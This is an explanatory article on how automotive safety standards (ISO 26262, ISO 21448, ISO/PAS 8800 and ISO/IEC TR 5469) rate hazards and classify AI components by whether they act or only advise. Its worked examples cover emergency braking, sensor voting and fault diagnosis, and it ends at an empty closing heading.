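# Automated decisions in safety-relevant vehicle electronics: when AI may act and when it should only advise

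## How car makers decide how safe an electronic function must be

An automated decision in a vehicle is an output that changes what the vehicle does, or withholds a safety reaction, without a person approving it first. Automatic emergency braking is a familiar example. A camera or radar scans the road ahead, software estimates whether a collision is close, and the car brakes if the driver does nothing. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of this work, mostly recognising other vehicles and pedestrians. Engineers and regulators disagree about how far AI should make such decisions and when it should only advise the driver. Much of that disagreement concerns how bad a wrong decision would be, and the car industry has a formal method for assessing this that is not specific to AI.

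The method applies to E/E systems, meaning the electrical or electronic systems in a vehicle together with their software, such as braking control or battery management. It comes from ISO 26262, a series of standards that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2011 and revised in 2018. The series covers functional safety, which is narrower than safety in the everyday sense. It means that malfunctioning E/E systems cause no unreasonable risk, so a system that meets the standard still carries some risk. What counts as unreasonable is a social judgement. The standard's definition refers to what is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts" (reproduced in Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018, *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*).

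### Severity, exposure and controllability

In a study for the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, Becker and colleagues applied the first phase of ISO 26262 to an ordinary hydraulic brake system with antilock brakes, traction control and stability control. They first identified nine hazards at the level of the whole vehicle, including unintended deceleration and insufficient deceleration. They then described 201 driving situations by combining speed, road surface, road shape, manoeuvre, traffic and pedestrians. For each hazard in each situation, they pictured the likely crash and assigned three classes.

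Severity runs from S1 (light and moderate injuries) through S2 (severe injuries, survival probable) to S3 (survival uncertain, or death). Exposure measures how often a car is in the driving situation, not how likely the failure is. It runs from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability), and a situation that fills more than a tenth of driving time is E4. Controllability runs from C1 (simply controllable) through C2 (normally controllable) to C3 (difficult to control, or uncontrollable). It takes into account the reactions of everyone involved, including people outside the car.

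ISO 26262 sets out the 36 combinations in a lookup table, but adding the three class numbers gives the same results. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. ASIL stands for Automotive Safety Integrity Level and sets how rigorously engineers must meet a safety requirement, with D the strictest. QM stands for quality management and means that the function needs no ASIL because ordinary good practice is enough. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) lists the standard's methods for handling software errors, which show how the level affects design. At ASIL C the standard highly recommends that software degrade gracefully when something fails, and at ASIL D it also highly recommends an independent parallel channel.

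A hazard takes the worst rating it receives in any situation. Even a deadly hazard can be rated QM, the lowest rating, if the situations in which it occurs are rare enough or people can easily control it.

### Unwanted full braking on a motorway

Suppose the brake electronics apply full braking at 130 km/h in heavy traffic, with nothing in the way. A rear-end collision at that speed can kill, so severity is S3. People often drive in motorway traffic, so exposure is E4. The driver cannot easily stop the car from braking, and the driver behind has almost no time to react, so controllability is C3. The total is 10, which gives ASIL D. Becker and colleagues also rated unintended deceleration ASIL D. Only one of the 36 combinations gives that rating, so they must have found at least one situation with these classes.

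A limiter between the software that requests braking and the brakes could cap deceleration at 0.2 g, a fifth of the acceleration of gravity. Becker and colleagues note that some manufacturers use a threshold of about this size to define unintended deceleration. If the driver behind needs 1.5 seconds to react, full braking of about 1 g slows the car in front by 53 km/h and shrinks the gap by 11 metres in that time. At 0.2 g, the car slows by 11 km/h and the gap shrinks by about 2 metres. Most drivers can cope with that, so an analyst could defend C1, which alone lowers the total to 8, or ASIL B. If the analyst also accepts that any remaining collision would be a light one, S1, the total is 6 and the rating is QM.

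The strict requirement is now "never brake harder than 0.2 g", which must hold with ASIL D rigour because safety depends on it. But a limiter only compares a number with a threshold, so it needs no camera and doesn't have to recognise anything. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), a paper from BMW and partners, makes the same argument about lane keeping. Nobody can hold a car against extreme steering torque, even with both hands on the wheel, so the torque limiter needs ASIL D. A driver can usually correct a gentle drift out of the lane, so this failure normally rates QM, and engineers can show by road testing that it is rare enough. The paper's example figure is one failure in 1,000 hours.

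Such a limiter is a safety mechanism, a technical measure that detects or controls faults so that the car does not violate a safety goal. Emergency braking is harder to limit than lane keeping because it has to brake hard to be useful. A permanent cap of 0.2 g would prevent that, so any limit has to apply to something else, such as how long the car may brake.

The arithmetic is also less exact than it looks. In the NHTSA study, two analysts rated how well a driver could control unintended propulsion at high speed in heavy traffic. One chose C2 and the other C3, and they never agreed. A difference of one class changes the final rating by one letter. The rating also depends on which system the analysts are examining. Unintended swerving got only a B as a brake hazard because they assumed the steering still worked. The same swerve could rate higher in an analysis of the steering.

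### When a missing warning is dangerous

Warnings can carry an ASIL too. When electronics detect a fault, they try to bring the car to a safe state, an operating condition without unreasonable risk. For brakes, Becker and colleagues list safe states such as switching off stability control, or disabling all the electronic features and leaving the driver with the mechanical brake. Several of these states leave the car less capable and are acceptable partly because an amber or red light warns the driver to take more care.

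When a car loses its antilock function, a driver who has seen the warning light slows down and keeps a longer distance, so an analyst might rate controllability as C2. If the light stays dark, the driver discovers the loss during an emergency stop, and C3 is the more accurate rating. With severity and exposure unchanged, the change from C2 to C3 raises the required safety integrity level (ASIL) by one letter.

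Formally, the same result follows from inheritance. Salay and colleagues explain that a hazard's ASIL passes to the safety goal that addresses it, and then to every requirement that engineers derive from that goal. If the plan for meeting an ASIL D goal includes "warn the driver", the warning is also rated ASIL D. A reminder to refill the washer fluid stays at QM because no such plan depends on it. Drivers can also rely on a display when nothing has broken. The introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), for example, treats a driver's mistaken belief that a function is on as a direct cause of hazards.

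### Faults, weak designs and trained models

The examples so far have involved faults, such as a shorted sensor or a programming mistake that sends the wrong brake pressure. ISO 26262 covers both random hardware failures and systematic failures, which people build in. But *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), the part of the standard that contains the hazard analysis, excludes "nominal performance" from its scope, meaning how well a system does its job when everything works. Werling and colleagues use potholes as an example. Unless the specification requires an automated car to adapt its speed to bad road surfaces, engineers who follow ISO 26262 have no malfunction to analyse.

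A camera with no fault can still mistake a shadow for a car. This causes a false activation, an unnecessary intervention that endangers the driver behind just as one caused by a failed chip would. ISO 21448 covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It addresses incomplete specifications, as well as sensors and algorithms that work as built but not well enough.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) uses emergency braking as one of its examples. The measure is a tolerable rate rather than the letter produced by the hazard analysis above. Unwanted braking by the system must be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. If all vehicles in a country drive M kilometres a year and have A rear-end collisions, the benchmark distance is B = M / A kilometres per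 collision. The test engineers then treat false activations as independent random events that follow a Poisson distribution. If the true rate were one per B kilometres, the chance of driving a distance τ without any false activations would be e^(−τ/B), which falls to 5% when τ is about three times B. So if humans had one rear-end collision per million kilometres (a made-up figure), the test fleet would need to drive about three million kilometres without a false activation to support the claim with 95% confidence. Adding a safety factor increases the required distance.

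Betschinske and colleagues point out that this benchmark is too strict in one respect, because many false activations lead to no collision, and too lenient in another, because it wrongly assumes that emergency braking prevents every rear-end collision. They reviewed the known ways of shortening the test drive and found none that could fully replace it.

Programmers write the rules in ordinary software, but a machine-learned model gets its rules from examples. Engineers choose a mathematical structure with many adjustable numbers, often a neural network, feed it thousands of labelled images, and run an algorithm that adjusts the numbers until the outputs mostly match the labels. Salay and colleagues describe why this fits badly with ISO 26262. The model always has some error rate, which its developers can only estimate. The training images are a sample of what the car will meet, and the dangerous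 cases are often the rare ones. No one can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, though partial ones help. For example, discarding "pedestrians" more than nine feet tall removes some false detections.

If an AI model stops learning before the car is sold, its parameters stay fixed, so the model on the road is the one the engineers tested. When a model keeps learning in the customer's car, the test results apply only to an earlier version. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, call this continued learning an additional category of challenges and do not address it.

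ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers trained models. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a step short of a full standard. It adapts both older documents to AI components and overlaps with them. ISO 21448, for example, already includes the insufficiencies of AI algorithms in its scope. The specification is broader in that it also applies to AI that doesn't need to perceive traffic, such as a model that tunes an engine. It covers AI that provides a function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism, and relates these to the "usage levels" that another ISO document uses to classify AI by role.

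It contains no hazard analysis, which ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 still cover, so using AI does not change the ASIL. Unwanted full braking on a motorway is just as severe and just as hard to control whether the software was written by a programmer or trained. Using AI does change how hard it is to show that the software meets the requirements of its ASIL.

Some researchers criticise this division of labour. ISO concedes in ISO 21448 that a weak design could be counted as a systematic fault, but keeps the two apart because the remedies differ. Werling and colleagues argue that the split doubles work and can leave gaps. They also object that ISO 26262 expects engineers to resolve every error they find, which is impossible for a perception system. If a car must locate every pedestrian within 50 metres to an accuracy of one metre, thorough testing will always find a miss. Nolte and colleagues argue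 that much of what people blame on AI comes from the open road, where nobody can list every situation in advance, and that hand-written software would face the same problem. Both groups' criticisms seem right, and the second group's counts against arguments that treat AI as the only source of uncertainty.

### The driver as a fallback

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a person drives and must always watch the road, even when the car controls both steering and speed. A car whose only automation is emergency braking is at Level 0. At Level 3, the car drives itself under set conditions, and a person must take over on request. A Level 4 car drives itself under set conditions without needing a person to take over, and a Level 5 car does so under all conditions.

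The level of automation directly affects controllability. Werling and colleagues argue that a simple limiter and an attentive driver are enough up to Level 2, because the driver corrects the errors that the limiter lets through. BMW's first Level 3 system lets the driver look away from the road in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. An analyst can no longer count on a quick correction from a driver who is looking away, so the strict requirements apply to the perception software itself.

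### How far the next editions have come

All three documents are still in the editions described here, but two are under revision. The third edition of ISO 26262 is a working draft. The comment period on the second draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* closed on 3 March 2026, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* is at the same stage. The part with the hazard analysis is getting a new title, "Product development at the item level", according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the certification company UL expected publication sometime in 2027. That now looks optimistic, because the committee and voting stages are still ahead.

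ISO is turning ISO/PAS 8800 into a full standard in several parts. It dropped an earlier plan, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, in March 2026. On 7 October it registered two new projects, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, for definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, for general requirements, with room for later parts on particular AI methods. Work on a companion report with worked automotive cases, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, began in June. These changes will be slow to reach the road. The draft of ISO 26262 exempts systems already under development when the new edition appears, so cars being designed now will mostly follow the 2018 text.

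## How AI's role in a vehicle is classified

Putting a neural network into a braking function does not change the function's ASIL, but engineers still have to work out what extra evidence the network needs, which depends on how it is used. A network that triggers the brakes can hurt someone within a second. If a network only helps engineers sort test recordings, they have a chance to catch its mistakes before those mistakes cause harm.

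ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2024, contains a scheme for classifying AI's role. ISO/PAS 8800 refers to the report's usage levels. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report applies beyond cars and builds on IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard from which the car industry derived ISO 26262. *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, a workshop presentation by Egawa and Mariani (2022), describes how the drafters worked in liaison with the team that maintains IEC 61508.

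TR 5469 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. A safety function is meant to reach or keep a safe state when a specific hazardous event threatens. Emergency braking is a safety function for which that event is an imminent collision.

### Six usage levels

TR 5469 classifies AI components by usage level and AI technology class. The usage level, from A1 to D, describes the component's role. The technology class, from I to III, describes how far engineers can apply safety methods to the technology itself.

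Level A1 applies when AI is in a safety-relevant E/E system and can make automated decisions about what that system does, such as a neural network whose detections trigger emergency braking. Level A2 applies when AI is in such a system but cannot make those decisions. The report's example is AI that diagnoses faults within the system. According to a note, the evaluation can change with how much safety depends on the diagnosis.

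Levels B1 and B2 cover AI that engineers use only during development, such as an offline tool that helps write or test the braking software. They differ in whether automated decision-making is possible.

At level C, the AI can affect a safety function indirectly but is not part of one. The report's example is a technique that changes the demand rate, which is how often a safety system has to act. Suppose a learned model in the cruise control chooses the distance to the car ahead. If it keeps a short gap, emergency braking has to activate more often, even though the braking system is unchanged. Level C also includes AI that clearly reduces risk further, as long as the risk would be acceptable without it.

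Level D is for AI that is outside the safety function and does not affect it, because engineers have separated the two well enough and controlled the AI's behaviour. A voice assistant could qualify if it runs in an isolated part of the car's computer.

The level depends on which safety function is being analyzed. The cruise control model is at level C in an analysis of emergency braking. If the cruise control has its own safety requirements, the same model is at level A1 in an analysis of cruise control.

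### Three technology classes

In class I, engineers can develop and review the AI using existing functional safety standards. In class II, those standards are only partly sufficient, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk as much as necessary. In class III, the existing standards do not work, and no known methods give the AI the properties it needs.

Engineers show that a component belongs in class II by working through three stages: acquiring the data, learning from it, and producing outputs. For each stage, they list the properties they want, such as robustness or verifiability, and turn these into concrete questions. For verifiability, Egawa and Mariani's example is how to determine when verification is complete. Engineers then choose methods that answer the questions and set acceptance criteria.

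This is hard for a pedestrian detector, because nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. TR 5469 describes a partial solution from some standards for sensors that detect people. These standards break the task into smaller functions, in which a certain number of pixels or measurements must return a value within a stated tolerance. Engineers can trace and test these requirements regardless of which software meets them.

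A single component can have parts in different classes. The program libraries that run a neural network are ordinary code, so they are class I, while the deep learning model itself is more likely class II or III. The class also depends on how the model got its parameters. If an engineer sets the numbers in a simple linear formula by hand, the formula is class I. A model with learned parameters can also be class I if engineers can analyse and verify the parameters afterwards, but most neural networks have too many for that.

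The line between classes II and III can move because it depends on which methods exist. TR 5469 describes methods for class III as lacking "at the time of publication". It sets no threshold for how good a method must be, so two competent teams could put the same pedestrian detector in different classes.

### What the table leaves open

TR 5469 includes a table of usage levels against technology classes. Five of its six rows are identical, so a shorter version contains the same information.

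| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III | Learning during use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2, C | Existing risk-reduction concepts apply | "Appropriate set of requirements" | No adequate methods known | No |
| D | Existing risk-reduction concepts apply | Existing risk-reduction concepts apply | Existing risk-reduction concepts apply | Possible |

The report calls this an example of a classification table. Technical reports contain no requirements, so a car maker cannot comply with the table or violate it. The table also has no column for severity. Two components at level A1 can have safety requirements rated ASIL A and ASIL D, and only the hazard analysis shows the difference.

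According to the report's introduction, the scheme gives a qualitative overview of the relative risk of different combinations. Yet a class II network that triggers the brakes gets the same entry as a class II network that helps engineers write tests. A footnote explains that engineers establish the appropriate requirements for each level from existing concepts and the literature the report reviews. The requirements can therefore differ a great deal between A1 and B2, but the table does not show how. The table offers little support for the view that AI should advise and never act, because it allows class II AI at A1 on the same general terms as at the other levels down to C.

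The entry for class III is surprisingly strict at the development levels. An engineer might ask a large language model for test ideas and reject the bad ones. If the model is class III, which is at least arguable, the table lists no adequate method for this use, yet it allows a class III model in the running car at level D. This difference makes sense if only influence on the safety function matters, since a flawed tool, unlike an isolated voice assistant, can leave a flaw in the braking software. But the table doesn't account for the engineer's ability to check the tool's output, which is a factor in the rules for development tools.

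Footnotes to the table restrict learning to the development phase at every level except D. This rules out an emergency braking model that adapts to its owner's driving style. The main text is less strict and calls only for very careful consideration before anyone uses a system that changes its own behaviour at levels A to C. Manufacturer updates are different because engineers retrain and test the model before sending the new version to every car, so the learning happens before use. The report treats regular updates as a managed process.

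The definition of B1 is ambiguous. The level applies to AI used only in development, where "automated decision-making of the function developed using AI technology is possible". If this means decisions made by the finished function, a tool that drafts code for emergency braking would be at B1, because the brakes act on their own, and the same tool would be at B2 when it drafts code for a warning light. If it means decisions made by the tool, the tool would be at B1 if its code went into the car without review and at B2 if an engineer had to approve each piece.

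The definition of B2 mentions only decisions "of the function", which favours the first reading. The second would be more useful in practice, since it depends on whether anyone checks the tool's work. Neither reading covers a network that engineers train in the laboratory and then install in the car. That network belongs at A1 or A2 because the AI is used in the car as well as during development.

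### Where the decision to brake is made

The difference between A1 and A2 depends on the term "automated decision-making", which is not in TR 5469's list of definitions. A note mentions "Sense-Understand-Decide-Act" as one way to describe an AI system. Human factors researchers have long used a similar division. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the process into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

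Emergency braking in a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, might go through these stages as follows (the figures are invented):

1. A camera records the road ahead.
2. A learned detector marks a pedestrian in the image, and further software estimates the distance as 15 metres.
3. A hand-written rule divides the distance by the closing speed. The result is 1.1 seconds to collision. The rule requests full braking if the result is below 1.2 seconds and the driver has not reacted.
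4. The brake controller builds up pressure. At 0.9 g the car needs about 11 metres to stop, so it halts roughly 4 metres before the pedestrian, ignoring the short delay while the pressure builds.

A manufacturer could argue that the AI in this chain makes no decisions, because it only analyses an image and the choice to brake comes from a rule that any engineer can read and check. On that argument, the detector would belong at A2.

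If the detector mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, it passes on the same output, the rule performs the same division, and the car brakes hard unnecessarily, even though the rule itself is correct. If the pedestrian is real but the detector is only 40% confident, and the designers set it to discard anything below 50%, the rule has nothing to calculate and the car drives on. In both cases the detector's error determines what the car does, because the rule has no other information that could contradict it.

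So it is better to define an automated decision by its effect than by its stage. A component makes automated decisions if a wrong output from it, with everything else working as designed, can by itself change what the vehicle does or block a safety reaction before a person has approved it. The learned detector meets this definition, so it belongs at A1. The wording of A1 allows this, since it requires only that automated decision-making "using AI technology" be possible.

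### When two sensors have to agree

The words "by itself" matter because many cars have both a camera and a radar, and the answer then depends on how the designers combine them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each sensor's software reports a nonexistent obstacle in 1 of 1,000 doubtful scenes, misses 1 of 100 real obstacles, and makes its mistakes independently of the other.

| Condition for braking | False activations | Missed obstacles |
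|---|---|---|
| Both must report an obstacle | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 2 in 100 |
| Either report is enough | about 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two of three sensors must agree | about 3 in 1,000,000 | about 3 in 10,000 |

If the camera and radar must agree before the car brakes, a mistake in the camera's network cannot cause false braking by itself, but it can still prevent necessary braking. If either sensor's report is enough, the mistake can cause false braking but cannot prevent necessary braking by itself. An engineer should therefore apply the test twice, once to unwanted action and once to missing action. A claim that radar "confirms" the AI's detections usually covers only unwanted action. With a third sensor and a majority vote, no single mistake can cause false braking or prevent necessary braking.

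These figures assume that mistakes are independent, but real sensors may fail together in heavy rain. Networks trained on the same recordings may also share blind spots. Egawa and Mariani list ways to make redundant AI components less alike, including separate teams, different training data and different kinds of sensors. If two networks are so alike that they fail in the same scenes, the analyst should treat them as one component when applying the test.

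### Approving, vetoing and overriding

The test also depends on what counts as approval. Parasuraman and colleagues' paper includes a ten-point scale for choosing an action. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. The boundary between advice and automated decision lies between these two levels. Emergency braking typically warns the driver and then brakes if the driver doesn't respond, so silence counts as consent. The system exists largely for distracted drivers, who would count as consenting to any action simply because they didn't respond.

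The ability to override the system is an even weaker basis for classification. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) suggests that assistance systems normally need no safety integrity level if a human can always override them. That works for a gentle steering correction but not for unwanted full braking on a motorway, because the driver behind cannot override it.

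A decision can also be wrong when a person has approved it. TR 5469 gives the example of an automated car that drives slowly because of black ice. The driver does not see the ice or understand why the car is so cautious, and takes over. The test identifies which person or component makes the decision, and engineers need to know that before they can assess how well that person or component makes it.

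### Anti-lock brakes and end-to-end driving

Anti-lock brakes made automated decisions in cars long before AI did. The controller compares wheel speeds. If one wheel slows much faster than the car could, it is about to lock, so the controller releases and restores its brake pressure several times a second. Nobody approves these adjustments, and a wrong one could lengthen the stopping distance. Drivers accept the system, and engineers can assess it with ISO 26262, because its rules are short and people can examine them.

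A formula for wheel slip may count as AI under TR 5469, which defines an AI model as a "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation" and includes linear functions among its examples. This would make little practical difference, because such a formula would be class I, for which the table specifies the methods engineers already use. A learned pedestrian detector is difficult because it can make decisions and is also hard to verify.

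An end-to-end driving model puts nearly the whole chain into one network, trained on camera images and recordings of human driving to produce steering and speed commands, or a path for the next few seconds. Like the detector in the four-step chain, it clearly passes the test for automated decisions. In the four-step chain, engineers can log an intermediate output such as "pedestrian, 15 metres", compare it with the truth, and set separate requirements for the detector and the braking rule. An end-to-end model may have no such output unless its designers add one. Class II is therefore harder to justify for an end-to-end model, although the usage level is A1 in both designs.

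### Two cases near the boundary

AI that only informs people is difficult to classify. IEC 61508 ranks three ways of reducing risk: designing the hazard out, adding protective devices, and informing users. TR 5469 covers protective devices but offers no method for AI in the other two. However, it assigns level C or D to one kind of advisory system, a simulation that helps a human supervisor by predicting the outcomes of different decisions.

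The choice between levels C and D has large consequences. In an example from outside the car industry, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI system that helps plant operators understand where leaking gas will spread. An independent emergency shutdown system with conventional logic performs the safety function, so the paper rates the AI as level D and notes that this level allows the model to keep updating during use.

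The shutdown system works without the AI, which is a good argument against level A but a less convincing one for level D. If the AI wrongly predicts that a corner of the room will stay free of gas, an operator may ventilate too late, and the emergency shutdown then has to act more often. TR 5469 uses a change in how often a safety system must act as its example for level C. At level C, the model could not learn during use, and there would be no accepted method for a class III model. The same question arises for a collision warning in a car that also has emergency braking, because a driver who gets poor warnings will need the emergency braking more often.

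The other case comes from *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm. It examines a feature that steers on suitable motorways while the driver watches the road with hands off the wheel. Learned perception software checks conditions such as the lane markings and permits the feature only when they are good enough. If it wrongly accepts a road, drivers may let go of the wheel where they still need to steer.

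Abbaspour and colleagues rated the safety goal against unintended activation as QM because the driver remains responsible. They then analysed the same feature under ISO 21448 and found a hazard with severity S2 (severe injuries) and controllability C2 (normally controllable). These classes give a QM rating only if they put exposure at E1 or E2. At E3, the rating would be ASIL A.

By the test, the perception software makes an automated decision, since one wrong output removes a safety block. Its usage level is less clear. A1 requires a "safety-relevant" system, and a manufacturer could argue that a function rated QM is not one. The AI would then drop to C or even D because of a single judgement about exposure. Abbaspour and colleagues argue that engineers too often treat a QM rating as proof that a component cannot cause harm, and their example supports this. It is safer to settle first whether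 the AI decides, and then use the hazard analysis to determine how much that matters.

### From "not recommended" to conditional use

IEC 61508 used to discourage AI far more strongly. It grades safety functions by Safety Integrity Level (SIL), from 1 to 4, which corresponds roughly to the ASIL in cars. The 2010 edition of its software part, IEC 61508-3, lists design techniques with a recommendation for each level. It rates "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" as "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4, and is neutral at SIL 1. Engineers may still use a technique that is "not recommended" if they can justify it to the assessor.

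Car makers did not treat this as a ban. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an early 2018 blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, notes that ISO 26262 did not mention AI at the time, so in theory engineers should have fallen back on IEC 61508. Yet AI was already widespread in new automotive technology, and the post raises the possibility that companies meant it only for driver assistance.

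The entry was probably never about pedestrian detectors. Braband and Schäbe, who work for Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, looked up its description in another part of the standard. The description covers AI that forecasts and corrects faults or supports maintenance, using rules that engineers might derive directly from the specification. That sounds like the rule-based expert systems of earlier decades. Braband and Schäbe conclude that the standard's writers objected to a control system that rearranges itself after a fault, because nobody could predict what it would do next. AI that performs the control function itself is part of the design rather than a reaction to a fault.

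This reading fits the text, but the concern about predictability applies to trained models too. Braband and Schäbe answer that a model can be statistically predictable. They propose treating its errors like random hardware failures and giving them a share of the same allowed failure rate. If a function may fail dangerously once in 10 million hours and hardware failures account for half of that rate, the model may cause one dangerous failure in 20 million hours.

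The weak point is that hardware failures occur in individual cars at different times, whereas every car with the same AI model will misread the same shadow in the same way. Braband and Schäbe themselves come close to this objection when they warn that one misclassified training example can mean a cluster of similar errors on the road. Evidence could instead come from experience in use. They put the requirement for SIL 1 at three million failure-free hours and consider such totals hard to reach. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, would reach that total in 300 days. But the model would have to stay unchanged, the cars would have to drive in similar conditions, and someone would have to notice every failure.

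The third edition of IEC 61508 instead adopts the technology classes from TR 5469, according to the draft scope of its first part on the British standards body BSI's page *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. The standard applies to class I software, and to class II software in combination with additional requirements from a new series, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The scope mentions class III only to note that the integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs it. BSI's draft scope for the software part also mentions class III, but the sentence is too garbled to tell whether the standard covers it. IEC registered the final draft of the software part for formal approval on 1 June 2026, according to a project listing by the Albanian standards body DPS. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects the new edition to be published in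 early 2027.

TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is a technical specification, so it can contain requirements. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and worked examples. BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, the proposal for the guidance part, describes a joint working group of the committees for AI and for functional safety. Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, explained the demand for such rules in a mailing list post (Kindermann, 2025, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*). He wrote that an engineer who used AI in a safety function today would have to defend taking that risk, but that at some point an engineer may have to explain leaving out AI that would have prevented an accident.

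Progress has been slow. The requirements part was registered as a project in May 2024, according to the standards site Genorma. The comment period on the committee draft of the examples part closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute, so that part still has to pass through later stages. In a talk abstract, the safety consultancy exida says the path is longer than the group first expected, and asks whether the proposed methods suit the task or whether the crucial ones are still missing. If the new IEC 61508 appears before TS 22440 is ready, it will refer engineers with a class II component to unpublished requirements.

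## AI that diagnoses faults

TR 5469 uses fault diagnosis as its example of level A2, but much diagnostic software does not belong at that level. The level depends on whether the diagnostic is "critical to maintaining the functional safety of the system", in the wording the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, or only a minor contributor among many.

In a brake system where an electric pump builds up the pressure, a learned model can use the motor current, fluid pressure and pedal travel to classify the pressure sensor as working or faulty. The model can be harmless or safety-critical, depending on what the manufacturer connects it to.

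### One diagnosis, three uses

The manufacturer can send the model's findings to a workshop, where a technician reads them at the next service, checks the sensor with a separate gauge and decides whether to replace it. A false alarm wastes an hour of labour. A missed fault leaves the car no worse off than it would be without the model, as long as nobody has dropped another check because of it. This use of AI is advisory, and level A2 fits.

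The manufacturer can also let the diagnosis trigger a protective reaction. When the model reports a faulty sensor, the car switches off emergency braking and stability control and turns on a warning light. This is a reasonable safe state if the sensor is faulty, but a false alarm disables emergency braking in a car whose brakes are fine, without anyone's approval. The model makes an automated decision, so it belongs at A1.

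When a car keeps every function on unless the model reports a fault, the absence of a report also counts as an automated decision, though one that is easier to overlook. For example, if the pressure sensor sticks at a high reading, the controller calculates that the brakes already have enough pressure and stops the pump early. If the model misses the fault, it raises no alarm and sends no command, so no safety reaction follows and the next emergency stop is too weak.

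The test for automated decisions is what a wrong output can do while everything else works as designed. It has to be adjusted for fault diagnosis, because a missed fault does no harm in a car without faults. The analyst must assume that the fault is present and check whether anything else would catch it. If a simple comparison with a second pressure sensor would also reveal the problem, the model is one contributor among several and A2 is defensible. If nothing else would reveal it, the model belongs at A1.

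A workshop report can become a safety measure without any change to the software when a manufacturer lengthens the interval between brake inspections because the model monitors the brakes. Safety then depends on the model not missing faults.

ISO 26262 treats a diagnosis that the car relies on as part of a safety mechanism. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, a reprinted conference paper (In Compliance, 2016), uses an electric power steering system as an example. If the current in the steering motor is implausibly high, a software check opens a relay and cuts the power. The paper counts the current sensors, the microcontroller, the software and the relay as one safety mechanism. A learned model that replaced the software check would be part of that mechanism too.

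### How many faults a diagnosis must catch

Engineers express a part's failure rate in FIT, or failures per billion hours. Diagnostic coverage is the percentage of those failures that a safety mechanism detects and controls. In the steering example, the chip that drives the motor has a failure rate of 28 FIT and the current check covers 90% of those failures, which leaves 2.8 FIT uncovered.

ISO 26262 combines such figures into the single-point fault metric:

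single-point fault metric = 1 − (rate of failures that can violate the safety goal directly ÷ total failure rate of the safety-related hardware)

The targets rise with the ASIL. The table uses the values in Infineon's *AURIX™ MCU*, a support page from the chip maker.

| Target | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
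| Latent-fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| Rate of safety goal violations from random hardware failures | below 100 FIT | below 100 FIT | below 10 FIT |

Suppose a part fails at 100 FIT and a diagnosis detects 95% of its faults, leaving 5 FIT undetected. If this is the only part, the metric is 1 − 5/100, or 95%, which is enough for ASIL B but not for ASIL C. In Compliance uses 9,500 hours as a typical useful life for a car. In a million cars, the part would fail about 950 times over that life, and the diagnosis would miss about 48 of those failures.

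The remaining 5 FIT would satisfy even the ASIL D limit on the failure rate, the strictest in that row of the table, yet the same part fails a milder target in another row. Both targets are worth keeping because published failure rates for electronic components vary widely. If every rate in the calculation is too low by a factor of three, the absolute figure is too low by the same factor, but the ratio does not change.

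The metric applies to all the hardware behind a safety goal. If the system has a second 100 FIT part with 99% coverage, 6 of the 200 FIT remain uncovered, which gives 97%, just enough for ASIL C. A weak learned diagnosis can therefore go unnoticed when it is averaged with strong conventional ones.

The latent-fault metric covers faults that stay hidden, including faults in the diagnosis itself. If the steering relay is stuck closed, nobody notices until the chip fails and the relay does not cut the power, so the steering system in the example tests its relay at every start. A learned model needs a similar test. For instance, the car could feed a recorded fault into the model at start-up and check that it still raises the alarm.

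### Where the 95% comes from

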